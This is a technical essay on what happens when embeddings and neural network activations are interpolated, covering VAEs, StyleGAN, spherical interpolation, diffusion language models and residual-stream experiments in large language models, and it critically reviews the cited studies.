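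Neither path is uniquely correct. Grosse and colleagues had proposed averaging the dual coordinates in 2013 for a wider class of distributions. *q-Paths* (2021) describes a family of paths, controlled by a number q, that runs from the average at q = 0 to the geometric mean at q = 1. In the example, q = 0.5 gives "the" a probability of about 0.50.

Park and colleagues tried both methods in Gemma 3 4B. Halfway along the straight line between a context that favoured "Paris" and one that favoured "Berlin", the city names became less likely, while "the" and "called" became more likely. Dual interpolation spread the probability over the likely tokens of both contexts.

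They found the same contrast in MetaCLIP 2, which embeds text and images in one space and can rank images by how well they match a caption. A picture of a black-and-white dog had a much higher probability halfway between the embeddings of "a black dog" and "a white dog" than at either caption's embedding.

The three-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose the picture of the black-and-white dog has the vector (1, 0.71, 0.71), which is as long as the vectors for the black dog and the white dog. Its dot product is about 1.71 with either caption and with their midpoint. The pictures of the black dog and the white dog each have a dot product of 2 with their own caption, 1 with the other caption, and 1.5 with the midpoint. If the softmax first multiplies every score by 10, the probability of the black-and-white dog picture rises from about 5% at either caption to 80% at the midpoint.

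The outcome depends on which pictures are candidates. Without a picture of a black-and-white dog, the two remaining pictures would tie at the midpoint. The Gemma and MetaCLIP examples illustrate a mathematical identity, so they could not have contradicted it, but they do show that what two endpoints share can be meaningful in real models.

The identity also applies only where the vector feeds directly into a softmax. Park and colleagues leave the middle layers of language models to future work. A generator that turns an embedding into a sentence passes it through many nonlinear layers before any softmax, so its output at the midpoint doesn't have to be a geometric mean.

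### Straight lines across a curve

The feature-by-feature prediction still holds when a concept occupies a plane instead of a single direction, but the line between two embeddings can leave the part of the plane that real inputs use. For example, Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the weekdays in a circle. If the circle has radius 1, the line between two days is a chord, and its midpoint is inside the circle at a distance of cos(θ/2) from the centre, where θ is the angle between the days.

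| Endpoints | Angle | Length of the line | Midpoint's distance from the centre | Gap to the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 51° | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Monday and Wednesday | 103° | 1.56 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Monday and Thursday | 154° | 1.95 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

If the days of the week lie on a circle, the midpoint of Monday and Wednesday points towards Tuesday. The midpoint of Monday and Friday, however, points between Saturday and Sunday, because the shorter way round the circle goes through the weekend. If the twelve months lie on a circle, the midpoint of January and July is the centre, which doesn't point to any month.

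Different encoders also give different results along the line from Monday to Wednesday. The reading on Tuesday's direction is 0.62 at both ends, so it is 0.62 at every point between them. An encoder that keeps only the strongest day switches from Monday to Tuesday at about t = 0.31 and from Tuesday to Wednesday at about t = 0.69. An encoder with a threshold of 0.8 identifies every real weekday correctly but detects no day from about t = 0.16 to t = 0.84.

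Short lines do much better than long ones. For a gentle curve, the gap at the midpoint is approximately

gap ≈ L² / (8r)

where L is the length of the line and r is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there. For Monday and Tuesday the formula gives 0.09, close to the true 0.10. Halving the length of the line divides the gap by about four.

In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) states a general result for activations that lie on a smooth surface with limited curvature. If two points on the surface are close enough, the distance between the straight line joining them and the shortest path along the surface grows at most in proportion to the square of the distance between the points. Mabrok suggests this is why vector arithmetic works well for nearby points but can fail for distant ones.

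This result comes from geometry and holds for any smooth surface, so it is not specific to language models. How close the two points must be depends on the surface's curvature, which has to be measured. The embeddings of two paraphrases may well be close enough for the result to apply, but it guarantees nothing about the line between the embeddings of two sentences on unrelated topics.

### Do half-strength mixtures occur in real inputs?

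When embeddings lie on a curve, the straight line between two of them leaves the region of real inputs. This can also happen when every feature is a single direction. In the additive version, the vector of each real input is a sum of features, but a sum of features need not be the vector of a real input. In the dog example, "black" might be close to 0 or 1 for nearly every picture in the training data, so a strength of 0.5 almost never occurs.

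The effect of a strength of 0.5 then depends on how the later layers respond. A layer that ignores strengths below 0.6 would treat the midpoint as a dog without a colour, while one that ignores only strengths below 0.4 would treat it as a dog with both colours. Linearity is compatible with either layer. If no training input had a strength between 0.1 and 0.9, the two layers would behave alike on all the training data, so training would not favour either.

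In Gupta and colleagues' sentences about uncertain weekdays, the activation stayed near one day's angle. The midpoint of the line between two days has an angle halfway between them, so in this case the interpolated mixture differs from the natural one.

SAE features don't reliably reveal whether a vector is familiar to the model either. Zhang and colleagues point out that SAE training rewards accurate, sparse reconstructions of the vectors in its sample but doesn't control when features activate on other vectors. They trained SAEs on image embeddings with and without pictures of tench, a fish, and measured how well the features detected tench. Their measure was F1, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect detector. With tench in the training data, a single TopK feature scored 0.98. Without tench, the best combination of features learned from other classes still scored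 0.80.

So features can partly describe an input of a kind the SAE never saw, and a sensible set of active features doesn't show that a midpoint resembles anything in the data. The tench result is also a favourable case, because the pictures were real photographs and tench was the easiest of the ten classes to separate from the rest.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that strong manual edits to single features of an embedding often changed its meaning in unintended ways and activated correlated features. These edits may also have moved the embedding far from those on which the SAE was trained. Interpolation is gentler because it makes no feature stronger than its higher endpoint value, but it can combine features that never occur together in real text.

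## Why do image and text generators produce sensible in-between outputs?

How sensible a generator's output is at the midpoint of two embeddings depends largely on which vectors it was trained on. Several training methods train it on points between the embeddings of real inputs, and would do so even if no concept corresponded to a direction in the embedding space.

### How a variational autoencoder fills the gaps

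An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an input x into a short vector z, and a generator (called a decoder in most papers), which rebuilds the input from z. Training a plain autoencoder optimizes only for accurate rebuilding. The encoder can therefore map inputs to vectors that are far apart, and the generator is not trained on the vectors between them.

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which dates from 2013, adds noise. For each coordinate of z, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training draws z at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the generator has to rebuild the input from the noisy vector. The loss for one input is

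L = −(average of log p(x | z)) + KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1) )

The first term is small when the generator gives the original input a high probability. The second, summed over the coordinates, is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and a fixed one called the prior, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one coordinate it equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The prior term is 3.8 for an input with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, but only 0.8 for one with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5. Minimising it therefore moves inputs towards the centre and keeps their noise large. Without it, training would shrink σ towards zero, because noise makes inputs harder to rebuild, and the VAE would become a plain autoencoder.

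Suppose two sentences have means of −1 and 1 on a single coordinate. If σ is 0.1, the midpoint is ten standard deviations from both, so the generator almost never receives it in training. If σ is 0.8, the midpoint is only 1.25 standard deviations away, and the generator often receives vectors near it. Both sentences are equally likely at the midpoint, so the loss is smallest when the generator gives each a probability of one half. The loss does not reward producing a third sentence with a meaning between the two.

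However, the noise encourages the model to place similar outputs near each other. Suppose two sentences about dogs and one about share prices must be placed at −1, 0 and 1 along one coordinate, in some order. The generator will sometimes produce a neighbouring sentence instead of the right one. Mixing up the two dog sentences adds less to the loss because they share words, so the loss is lower when they are side by side than when the share-price sentence is between them. Nearby points then decode to similar outputs, even if no concept has the same direction everywhere in the space.

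### The same line in two text autoencoders

In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) compared plain and variational autoencoders for sentences. They generated sentences from points along a straight line in each latent space, choosing the most likely word at every step.

In the plain autoencoder, one of the outputs on the line between "i went to the store to buy some groceries" and "horses are my favorite animal" was "horses are to buy any groceries". It takes words from both sentences, so in a limited sense it lies between them, but it isn't a plausible English sentence.

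The VAE's intermediate sentences were grammatical, but their meanings did not reliably lie between those of the endpoints. One path started with wanting to talk to someone, passed through "i want to be with you" and its negation, and ended at "she did n't want to be with him". The wording changed gradually, but the negation reversed the meaning in a single step. Another path went from "he was silent for a long moment" to "it was my turn" through "it was dark and cold", which has little to do with either.

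The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the plain autoencoder's line joined the encodings of two real sentences, while the VAE's lines joined random points in its latent space. The prior makes such points typical of what the generator received in training. A fairer test would encode many pairs of sentences, each with both models, and score the results. Bowman and colleagues showed a few examples without scores.

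In the VAE, a path between two encoded sentences also may not start or end at those sentences. For example, the VAE rebuilt "we looked out at the setting sun" as "they were laughing at the same time". Bowman and colleagues found that the vectors mostly captured the number of words, their parts of speech and some of the topic. The noise that fills the gaps between sentences also makes it harder to store exactly what each sentence says.

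### Training for good midpoints

The VAE's loss never mentions interpolation. Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer*, trained for it directly. They mixed the latent vectors of two images in proportions α and 1 − α, with α between 0 and 0.5, and decoded the mixture into an image x̂_α. A second network, the critic, learned to estimate α from that image. The autoencoder's loss was

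L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·critic(x̂_α)²

The added term is smallest when the critic estimates α as 0, the correct value for an unmixed image. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder to make decoded mixtures indistinguishable from reconstructed images.

The researchers tested this on artificial pictures of a line pointing outwards from the centre. The pictures differ only in the line's angle, so the correct path between two of them rotates the line steadily the shorter way round. The researchers measured how closely each output resembled a real line picture and how evenly the angle changed.

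| Autoencoder | Intermediate pictures | Change of angle |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Least realistic | Similar to several others |
| With dropout (randomly removing latent coordinates in training) | Somewhat more realistic | Abrupt jump |
| Denoising (rebuilds clean images from noisy ones) | Often one picture fading into the other | Poor |
| Variational | Realistic | Neither smooth nor direct |
| Adversarial (a critic enforces the prior) | Degraded in the middle | Smoothest of the standard designs |
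| With the interpolation critic | Most realistic | Smoothest, with an occasional detour |

With dropout, the unevenness score was 0.74 (0 is perfect), meaning that roughly three-quarters of the rotation happened in a single step. The adversarial autoencoder scored 0.14. Like Bowman and colleagues' sentences, the VAE's outputs were well formed but followed an indirect path.

The angle of a line is circular, like the day of the week, so a continuous encoder has to place the pictures on a closed loop. A straight path between two points leaves the loop, yet the version with the critic usually decoded the path as a smooth rotation. This is good evidence that training can make a straight path produce coherent outputs even when the concept isn't a direction.

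Berthelot and colleagues also tested whether a linear classifier could identify the digits in photographs of house numbers from their latent vectors. With 256 latent dimensions, accuracy was 85% for the autoencoder trained with the critic and 23% for the plain autoencoder, so they suggested that good interpolation and useful representations may be linked. But the adversarial autoencoder's interpolations on real images usually looked realistic, and it also reached only 23%, about the same as a classifier applied to raw pixels. The denoising autoencoder reached 78% and the VAE 66%, although their interpolations were typically blurrier. The researchers judged the interpolations by eye, but the results suggest that a model can produce realistic interpolations without linearly readable concepts, and vice versa.

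### StyleGAN and the length of a path

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator turns random vectors into images, and training improves it until a second network has trouble distinguishing those images from real photographs. Training therefore covers the whole range of random vectors, so any region the generator handled badly would show up as bad images.

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) illustrates a side effect of this with a set of portraits that contains no long-haired men. If masculinity and hair length were two straight directions in the space of random vectors, some vectors would combine them into a long-haired man, and the second network would reject the image. The generator therefore has to warp the space so that no vector produces a long-haired man. The images along a straight line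 through the warped space can then show features that appear in neither end image.

Their generator, StyleGAN, first passes the random vector z through eight layers to get another vector w, also with 512 numbers. The vectors w don't have to follow a fixed distribution, so the layers can undo much of the warping. To compare generators, the researchers introduced perceptual path length, which measures how much the image changes over tiny steps. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) writes it, for paths between random vectors z₁ and z₂, as

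average of d( G(slerp(z₁, z₂; t)), G(slerp(z₁, z₂; t + ε)) ) / ε²

G is the generator, slerp is spherical interpolation, ε is 0.0001, and d is an image distance that researchers fitted to human judgments of similarity. The formula divides by ε² because d grows with the square of a small change.

The score penalises sudden changes. If a total change of 1 is spread evenly along a path, the average squared speed is 1. If it all happens within a tenth of the path, the speed there is 10 and the average squared speed is 0.1 × 100 = 10. However, a generator that returned the same portrait for every vector would have a perfect score of 0, so path length is informative only alongside a measure of image quality and variety.

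StyleGAN did better than a conventional generator on this measure and on a test of how well attributes separate linearly. Karras and colleagues concluded that its representation was more linear. The separation test supports that more directly, since a generator whose output changes gradually can produce a smooth path even if the representation is curved.

Developers then made smoothness a training goal. The second version of StyleGAN, described in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019), added a penalty based on path length. The penalty also made it much easier to work backwards from an image to a latent vector. *Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (2025) applies the path length measure to autoencoders whose generator is a diffusion model, dividing each path into equal intervals instead of choosing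 the position t at random.

### Why midpoints are too short

GANs, VAEs and diffusion models commonly use random vectors whose coordinates are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In 512 dimensions, each squared coordinate averages 1, so the squared length averages 512 and the length is about 22.6. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7, so nearly all the vectors lie in a thin shell.

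Each coordinate of the midpoint is the average of two independent numbers, so its variance is one half. The midpoint's squared length therefore averages 256, and its length is about 16, more than nine standard deviations below the usual 22.6. A random vector has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of being that short. A generator trained on random vectors is never trained on one that short, even though the midpoint is closer to the centre of the distribution than either endpoint.

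Spherical interpolation avoids the problem by following the arc:

slerp(a, b; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ]·a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ]·b

Here θ is the angle between a and b. Two random vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so at t = 0.5 both weights are about 0.71 instead of 0.5, which raises the length from 16 back to 22.6. If a and b differ in length, people usually interpolate their directions and choose the length separately.

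For perpendicular vectors, the squares of the two weights add up to 1 at every t. If we mix two independent random vectors with those weights, each coordinate of the result has variance 1, so the mixture has the same distribution as the vectors that the generator received in training. A generator that makes good images from nearly all random vectors must therefore make good images at nearly all points on such paths. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the generator represents concepts, but we can't infer from it whether the images lie between the endpoints.

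Mousavi, Lingsch and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Universal Latent Spaces for Operator Learning*, avoid the length problem by keeping every learned vector on a sphere. They trained an autoencoder on synthetic mathematical functions, then applied it to physical fields, such as the values of a flow at each point in space. They report that the whole latent space decodes to valid fields, and that paths along the sphere follow physical changes over time. The first result is easier to achieve than it sounds because a great many functions count as valid fields. The second is more interesting because the autoencoder wasn't trained on physical simulations, so its paths can't depend on physical concepts learned from examples. However, they also found edit directions that work across unrelated fields, so this space may have consistent directions too.

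### Blended vectors in diffusion language models

Length loss also matters in some language models. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of placeholder tokens and replaces several of them at each step. Some recent versions give each unfilled position a blend of the placeholder's vector and the average vector of the most likely tokens, so that the next step can use the model's tentative predictions.

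*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) measured these blends in LLaDA-8B, an open model. The placeholder and the average token vector were 89.4 degrees apart on average. Their midpoint was 0.86 times as long as the placeholder, and shorter than both vectors at 99.4% of positions. If the vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the factor would be 0.71, so the average token vector must have been about 1.4 times as long as the placeholder. The midpoint leaned towards the longer vector, which is why it covered 60% of the angle instead of half.

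Spherical blends worked better than linear ones in most tests on four models that had not been trained with blends. When Dream 7B wrote four tokens per step, it solved 18% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark without blends, 24% with linear blends and 32% with spherical ones. Linear blends still did worse after their length was restored. In LLaDA 1.5, for instance, they scored 38% on HumanEval, compared with 44% for spherical blends.

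Kawamura and colleagues infer that length alone doesn't account for the improvement. But a linear blend with its length restored passes through the same directions as a spherical one, because both stay in the plane of the two endpoints. They differ only in how far along the arc a given weight moves them. With the lengths implied for LLaDA-8B, a weight of 0.3 moves the linear blend about 31 degrees from the placeholder and the spherical blend about 27. The researchers found that moving too far from the placeholder reduces accuracy, so a smaller weight might make the linear blend as accurate as the spherical one.

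Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpolation*, trained two versions of a small model with 169 million parameters, one using linear blends of token vectors and the other using spherical blends. With 256 steps, the linear version's text had a perplexity of 62.5 and the spherical version's had 53.7. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to another language model. The researchers attribute the difference to the spherical arrangement of the token vectors. The angle between the blended vectors was about 73 degrees, so a midpoint of equally long vectors would lose about 20% of its length. But the linear version learned an average weight of only 0.03, at which the loss is about 2%, so length loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The two versions also averaged the candidate tokens differently and learned different weights.

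Kawamura and colleagues also examined how blending inputs affects the model's predictions. They used 70 prompts with two possible answers, such as "New York" or "San Diego", where filling each position separately could give "New Diego". For each prompt, they ran the model on every combination of unblended tokens and combined the predictions as a weighted average and as a weighted geometric mean. In all four models, the predictions from spherical blends were closer to the geometric mean. This would follow from the algebra if the blended vectors fed directly into a softmax, but they pass through the whole network first. A geometric mean favours outputs that are likely under all the predictions being combined, which may help to explain why blended inputs can give consistent text.

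### How a denoiser pulls a blend back towards the data

An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps. At each step, a network called the denoiser estimates the clean image. If training minimises the squared error, the best estimate is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability.

We can calculate this for data with a single number. Suppose the only clean values are −1 for a black dog and 1 for a white dog, equally common, and the noise has standard deviation σ. For a noisy value y, the best estimate is

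tanh(y / σ²)

If a blend starts slightly on the white side, at y = 0.1, the estimate is 0.10 when σ is 1, 0.38 when σ is 0.5 and 0.99 when σ is 0.2. The denoiser returns an in-between estimate when the noise is strong, but as the noise decreases, the same y gives an almost pure white dog. A latent that resembles no training image can therefore still become a clear picture.

In this example, the output is well formed but doesn't lie between the endpoints, and a slightly different blend would give a black dog. If the data also contained many grey dogs at 0, the denoiser would pull blends near the middle towards those instead. So a gradual path depends partly on the training data containing intermediate cases.

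The repeated steps are important. Berthelot and colleagues' denoising autoencoder produced its image in one pass, and its interpolations often faded one picture into the other. A likely reason is that the best single guess at an ambiguous point is an average.

### Telling a meaningful path from a fluent generator

A text generator can hide an unusual latent in a similar way. It chooses each word partly based on the words before it, so it can finish a grammatical sentence even if the latent vector gives it little information.

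Bowman and colleagues saw an extreme case of this in most of their early training runs. The encoder gave every sentence the same distribution, equal to the prior, and the generator ignored z. Such a model behaves like an ordinary language model, so it can write a grammatical sentence at every point on any path. To keep the generator from ignoring z, they introduced the prior term gradually and hid some of the previous words from the generator during training, which made z more useful.

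Even then, z carried little information in their tests on newspaper text. The average KL term, an upper limit on that information, was 2 nats, enough to distinguish about seven equally likely sentences. It rose to 15 nats, enough for about three million sentences, when the generator had no access to previous words. But in a version without that access trained on novels, sentences decoded from random points were no longer plausible English. Much of the grammar therefore came from the generator's use of earlier words.

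Generators don't always write fluently. The plain autoencoder, for example, produced "horses are to buy any groceries." But today's generators write much better than those of 2015, so grammatical output is weaker evidence now. This also applies to the edited sentences from Prism.

If a text generator chooses the most likely word at every step, any difference between two outputs must come from their latent vectors rather than from random word choice. Such a difference shows that the vector affects the output, but not that a midpoint's output lies between those of the endpoints. To test that, researchers could decode the midpoints of ten pairs of sentences and ask judges to match each output to its pair. If the generator ignored the vector, the judges would match about 10% correctly. Researchers could also decode random vectors of the same length as the midpoints. If those outputs are just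 as grammatical, then grammatical midpoint outputs are not evidence about the paths between the endpoints.

Gradual change needs a separate check. Judges could try to put five different outputs from one path, shown in random order, back in sequence, which guessing would achieve once in 120 attempts. The number of repeated outputs also matters, because it shows whether a path changes at regular intervals or stays on one sentence for most of its length. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* lists only the unique sentences in its interpolation tables, which makes the paths easier to read but hides this difference.

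A more automatic test is to turn the decoded text back into a vector and measure how far it is from the point that produced it. Tennenholtz and colleagues (2023) used this kind of check for a language model trained to describe films from their embeddings, including imaginary films at points between real ones. A fluent but generic description would do badly, because its embedding would be about the same wherever the original point was. But a description that listed the themes of both films might also have an embedding near the midpoint without describing a film that makes sense. Researchers would still need human judges to assess whether the description is coherent, and would need to compare the distances with those for descriptions of real films.

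## What happens when activations inside a language model are interpolated?

During training, the later layers of a language model receive only activations computed from real text. Unlike the decoder of a VAE, they are not trained on midpoints between those activations. If they still produce sensible output from a midpoint, something other than such training must explain it.

### Between apples and bananas

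The simplest way to interpolate is at the input, between the embeddings of two words. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced one word of a prompt with a point on the straight line between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". They tested six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

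When the prompt asked whether the mixture was red, Llama 3's answer changed from "yes" at the apple end to "no" at the banana end. When it asked whether the mixture was a fruit, the answer was "yes" along the whole path. When the models were asked to repeat the word, they gave only words related to apples and bananas, so the midpoint isn't just the vector of a third word. For mixtures of "cats" and "dogs", the answer to whether they were animals was "yes" everywhere on the line, but the answer to whether they meowed depended on the position.

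The most surprising result was that, near the middle of the line, Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and to some extent Gemma 2 gave "green" as the most common colour. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models contain knowledge of a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler explanation is that apples and unripe bananas can both be green. As the Paris and Berlin example showed, a straight line at the last layer favours words that both endpoints make fairly likely. "Green" may become more likely for a similar reason, although the calculation isn't exact for a vector that still has to pass through the whole network.

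The researchers also mixed logical operators, such as AND with OR, and AND with XOR. The models often got the ordinary operators wrong, but the mixtures gave intermediate probabilities. Marro and colleagues compare this to fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. The intermediate probabilities could equally reflect uncertainty about which operator the model received.

For a larger test, they took 50 pairs of similar objects and asked four yes-or-no questions about each pair. One question was about a property of both objects, one was about a property of neither, and two were about a property of only one. The two sentences have to contain the same number of tokens, so only about 59% of the cases were usable. In 21% of the usable cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" was at least 0.05 outside the range between its endpoint values somewhere on the path. This share ranged from 10%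 in Gemma 2 to 32% in Llama 3.

Many of the transitions that Marro and colleagues call smooth seem fairly steep by their own measure. They divided the steepest slope on each path by the total change. If position runs from 0 to 1, a constant rate of change scores 1. The average score was 6.2, a slope at which the whole change would fit into about a sixth of the path. This average is hard to interpret because half of the questions should have the same answer at both ends, and dividing by a very small total change can make a negligible fluctuation look steep.

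In a related experiment, the researchers used a prompt that listed "apple" four times and asked for the number of fruits. They scaled down how much each apple counted in attention, by a factor between 0.1 and 1, and moved the apples' positions closer together to match. As the factor changed, Llama 3's most likely answer took each value from 1 to 4. Across similar counting prompts, the six models gave 2.9 times as many different answers as they would have if the count had stayed fixed. Training never includes this kind of input either, but the models still respond to it in an orderly way.

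### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) interpolated slightly deeper in the network and found much less gradual changes. They ran a model on one prompt and replaced its last-position activation after the first layer with a point on the straight line between that activation and another prompt's. They measured how far this moved the activation after the last layer from its original value. They repeated this for 50 points on each line, in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

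One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended with either "very" or "in". In Qwen2 0.5B, the output hardly changed at the start of the interpolation, jumped near the middle, and hardly changed after that. The difference in score between the two prompts' most likely next words followed a similar curve, so the jump reflected a change in the model's next-word prediction. Janiak and colleagues infer that activations fall into stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that small changes within a region have little effect.

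For pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The researchers take this to mean that both activations lie in the same region. However, each curve shows the change as a share of the total, so small and large total changes can look the same, and the shape alone can't establish that the output hardly changed. In larger Qwen2 models, the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller, perhaps because these models make more precise predictions even for similar prompts.

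The jumps come from training. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, the output of models with random weights changed almost in proportion to the distance travelled. The jumps became sharper as training went on, and they were sharper in larger models. While the output jumped once, hundreds or thousands of internal units in the last layer switched sign, so the jumps don't reflect small irregularities in the network.

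The pattern was weaker, but still clear, when the researchers interpolated after the seventh layer of Qwen2 1.5B. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

Heimersheim and Mendel, who had found such jumps in GPT-2 earlier in 2024, expected them because of superposition. A network can limit the effect of interference between features by not responding to small shifts in their readings. A layer that works this way will also not respond to the first part of a move towards another activation. The jumps are therefore compatible with concepts being directions, and they suggest that later layers apply something like a threshold to these readings.

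### How far the two results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of endpoints. "Apples" and "bananas" fit the same sentences and share most of their properties, much like "mist" and "dust", for which Janiak and colleagues also found gradual change. Their examples of the sharpest change involve words with different grammatical roles.

The location of the change matters too. Marro and colleagues altered one word in the middle of a question and left the rest unchanged, including the instruction to answer "yes" or "no". Janiak and colleagues replaced the activation at the position where the model makes its prediction, so the altered vector influences the output more directly.

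The measures also differ, but this difference should have made Marro and colleagues' curves look sharper. They measured probabilities, and softmax turns a steady change in log-odds into a steep change in probability. If the log-odds of "yes" rise at a constant rate from −10 to 10, the probability goes from 0.1 to 0.9 within 22% of the path, and its steepest slope is 5, about the average score for Llama 3. Janiak and colleagues measured distances before softmax, so this effect doesn't apply to their curves.

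The "smooth" transitions one group reports and the "sharp" ones the other reports may be more alike than they sound. Applying both methods to the same pairs would test this directly, but nobody has done so. Both groups agree that the output usually changes without passing through nonsense, but a path where the output changes in a single jump fails the test of gradual change.

### Artificial activations made from SAE features

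If an activation is a sum of features, researchers should be able to build a realistic one by adding up SAE features. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tried this in an early layer of the smallest GPT-2. They started from the features of a real activation and replaced them in three ways, always keeping the original strengths:

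- They chose the new features at random.
- They matched each new feature to the old one by how often it is active.
- They matched the strongest feature by frequency, and gave the other features the same cosine similarity to it as in the original.

Their first test used the fact that GPT-2's output jumps sooner on the way to a real activation than to a random point. They moved from real activations towards each kind of target in 100 small steps and recorded the step at which the output changed fastest. To compare two kinds of target, they used a statistic that is 0 if the two distributions of recorded steps are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They ran the test twice, first with steps of fixed length and then with steps that each covered 1% of the path.

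| Target | Average step of fastest change (fixed length) | Difference from real targets (fixed length) | Difference from real targets (share of path) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance | 52 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Features chosen at random | 51 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Features matched by frequency | 50 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Features matched by frequency and cosine | 43 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

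With steps of fixed length, the features matched by cosine came close to real activations. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a real activation is more than a "bag" of features and that the relations among its features matter. But the advantage of the cosine-matched features nearly disappeared when steps were measured as shares of the path, and features chosen at random then did slightly better. Much of the success of cosine matching must have come from placing the artificial activation at a realistic distance. The comparison with random points is more robust, since every combination of SAE features did better than random points on both scales.

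The second test started from the artificial activations and moved towards random points. A real activation is usually surrounded by a plateau, a stretch over which the output changes little. The researchers measured a plateau's width by counting the steps before the final activation had moved by a set amount. Real activations had the widest plateaus. Plateaus around the best artificial activations were about as wide as those around random points, and those around activations built from features matched only by frequency were even narrower. Errors in the SAE's reconstructions explained little of the gap between real and artificial activations.

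It isn't clear what the artificial activations lacked. The study didn't control which features occur together, so a sum might have combined features that never appear in the same text. It also covers only one layer of a model from 2019. But if sums with a realistic number of features at realistic strengths don't behave like real activations, there is even less reason to expect the midpoint between two unrelated prompts to do so, since it has about twice as many features at half strength.

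### A path along the weekdays

All these experiments used straight paths. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight paths with paths that follow the curve on which real activations lie. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition problems with weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as finding the day four days after Monday.

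The activations at layer 28 were averaged over all questions with the same answer, and these averages were reduced to 64 dimensions. A smooth curve drawn through them in order is a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages.

They drew a second curve through the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to every possible answer, with one extra category for all other tokens. To measure how far apart two sets of probabilities p and q are, they used the Hellinger distance:

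d(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖

This is 0 if p and q are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The outputs for the weekdays also form a loop, because the model puts most of the probability on the correct day and much of the rest on its neighbours.

Wurgaft and colleagues then found that distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the output curve at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months, 0.999 for letters and 0.999 for ages. When they used straight-line distances between activations instead, the correlations were 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

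These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers supplied the order of the answers. Suppose the 26 letters had unrelated vectors, all equally far apart. A curve through them in alphabetical order would still have a length roughly proportional to the number of letters it passed. So would a curve through the outputs, and the two lengths would correlate almost perfectly. The straight-line distances would all be equal, so they couldn't predict anything. The curves could therefore give high correlations and the straight lines low ones even if the model didn't represent the order at all.

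### Teleportation between days

The interventions are more informative. The researchers replaced the activation at layer 28 with 50 successive points on a path between two answers and let the last few layers run. The straight path is ordinary linear interpolation. The curved path interpolates the position on the curve instead:

x(t) = s((1 − t)u + tv)

Here u and v are the positions of the two answers, and s turns a position into an activation. If Tuesday is at position 1 and Friday at position 4, the halfway point is s(2.5), between Wednesday and Thursday.

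On the curved path, the probability moved from each answer to the next in order. On the straight path, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, which the researchers call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens exceeded that of any single answer.

The jumps imply that the model must use more than a flat circle to represent weekdays at this layer. If the weekdays lay on a flat circle and the model read the day from the angle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would still pass through the angles of Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Each day may also have a component of its own. The midpoint would then contain half of Monday's component and half of Thursday's, but none of Tuesday's or Wednesday's.

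To score the paths, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each output was from the nearest point on the output curve, using

distance(p, q) = −log( √(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + … )

and added up the distances along the path. A low score means that the outputs resemble those the model gives without intervention.

They also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without directing the search toward the activation curve. They then measured how well the resulting path matched that curve using R², where 1 is a perfect match.

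| Concept | Distance from natural outputs, curved path | Distance from natural outputs, straight path | R² of the path found from outputs | R² of the straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

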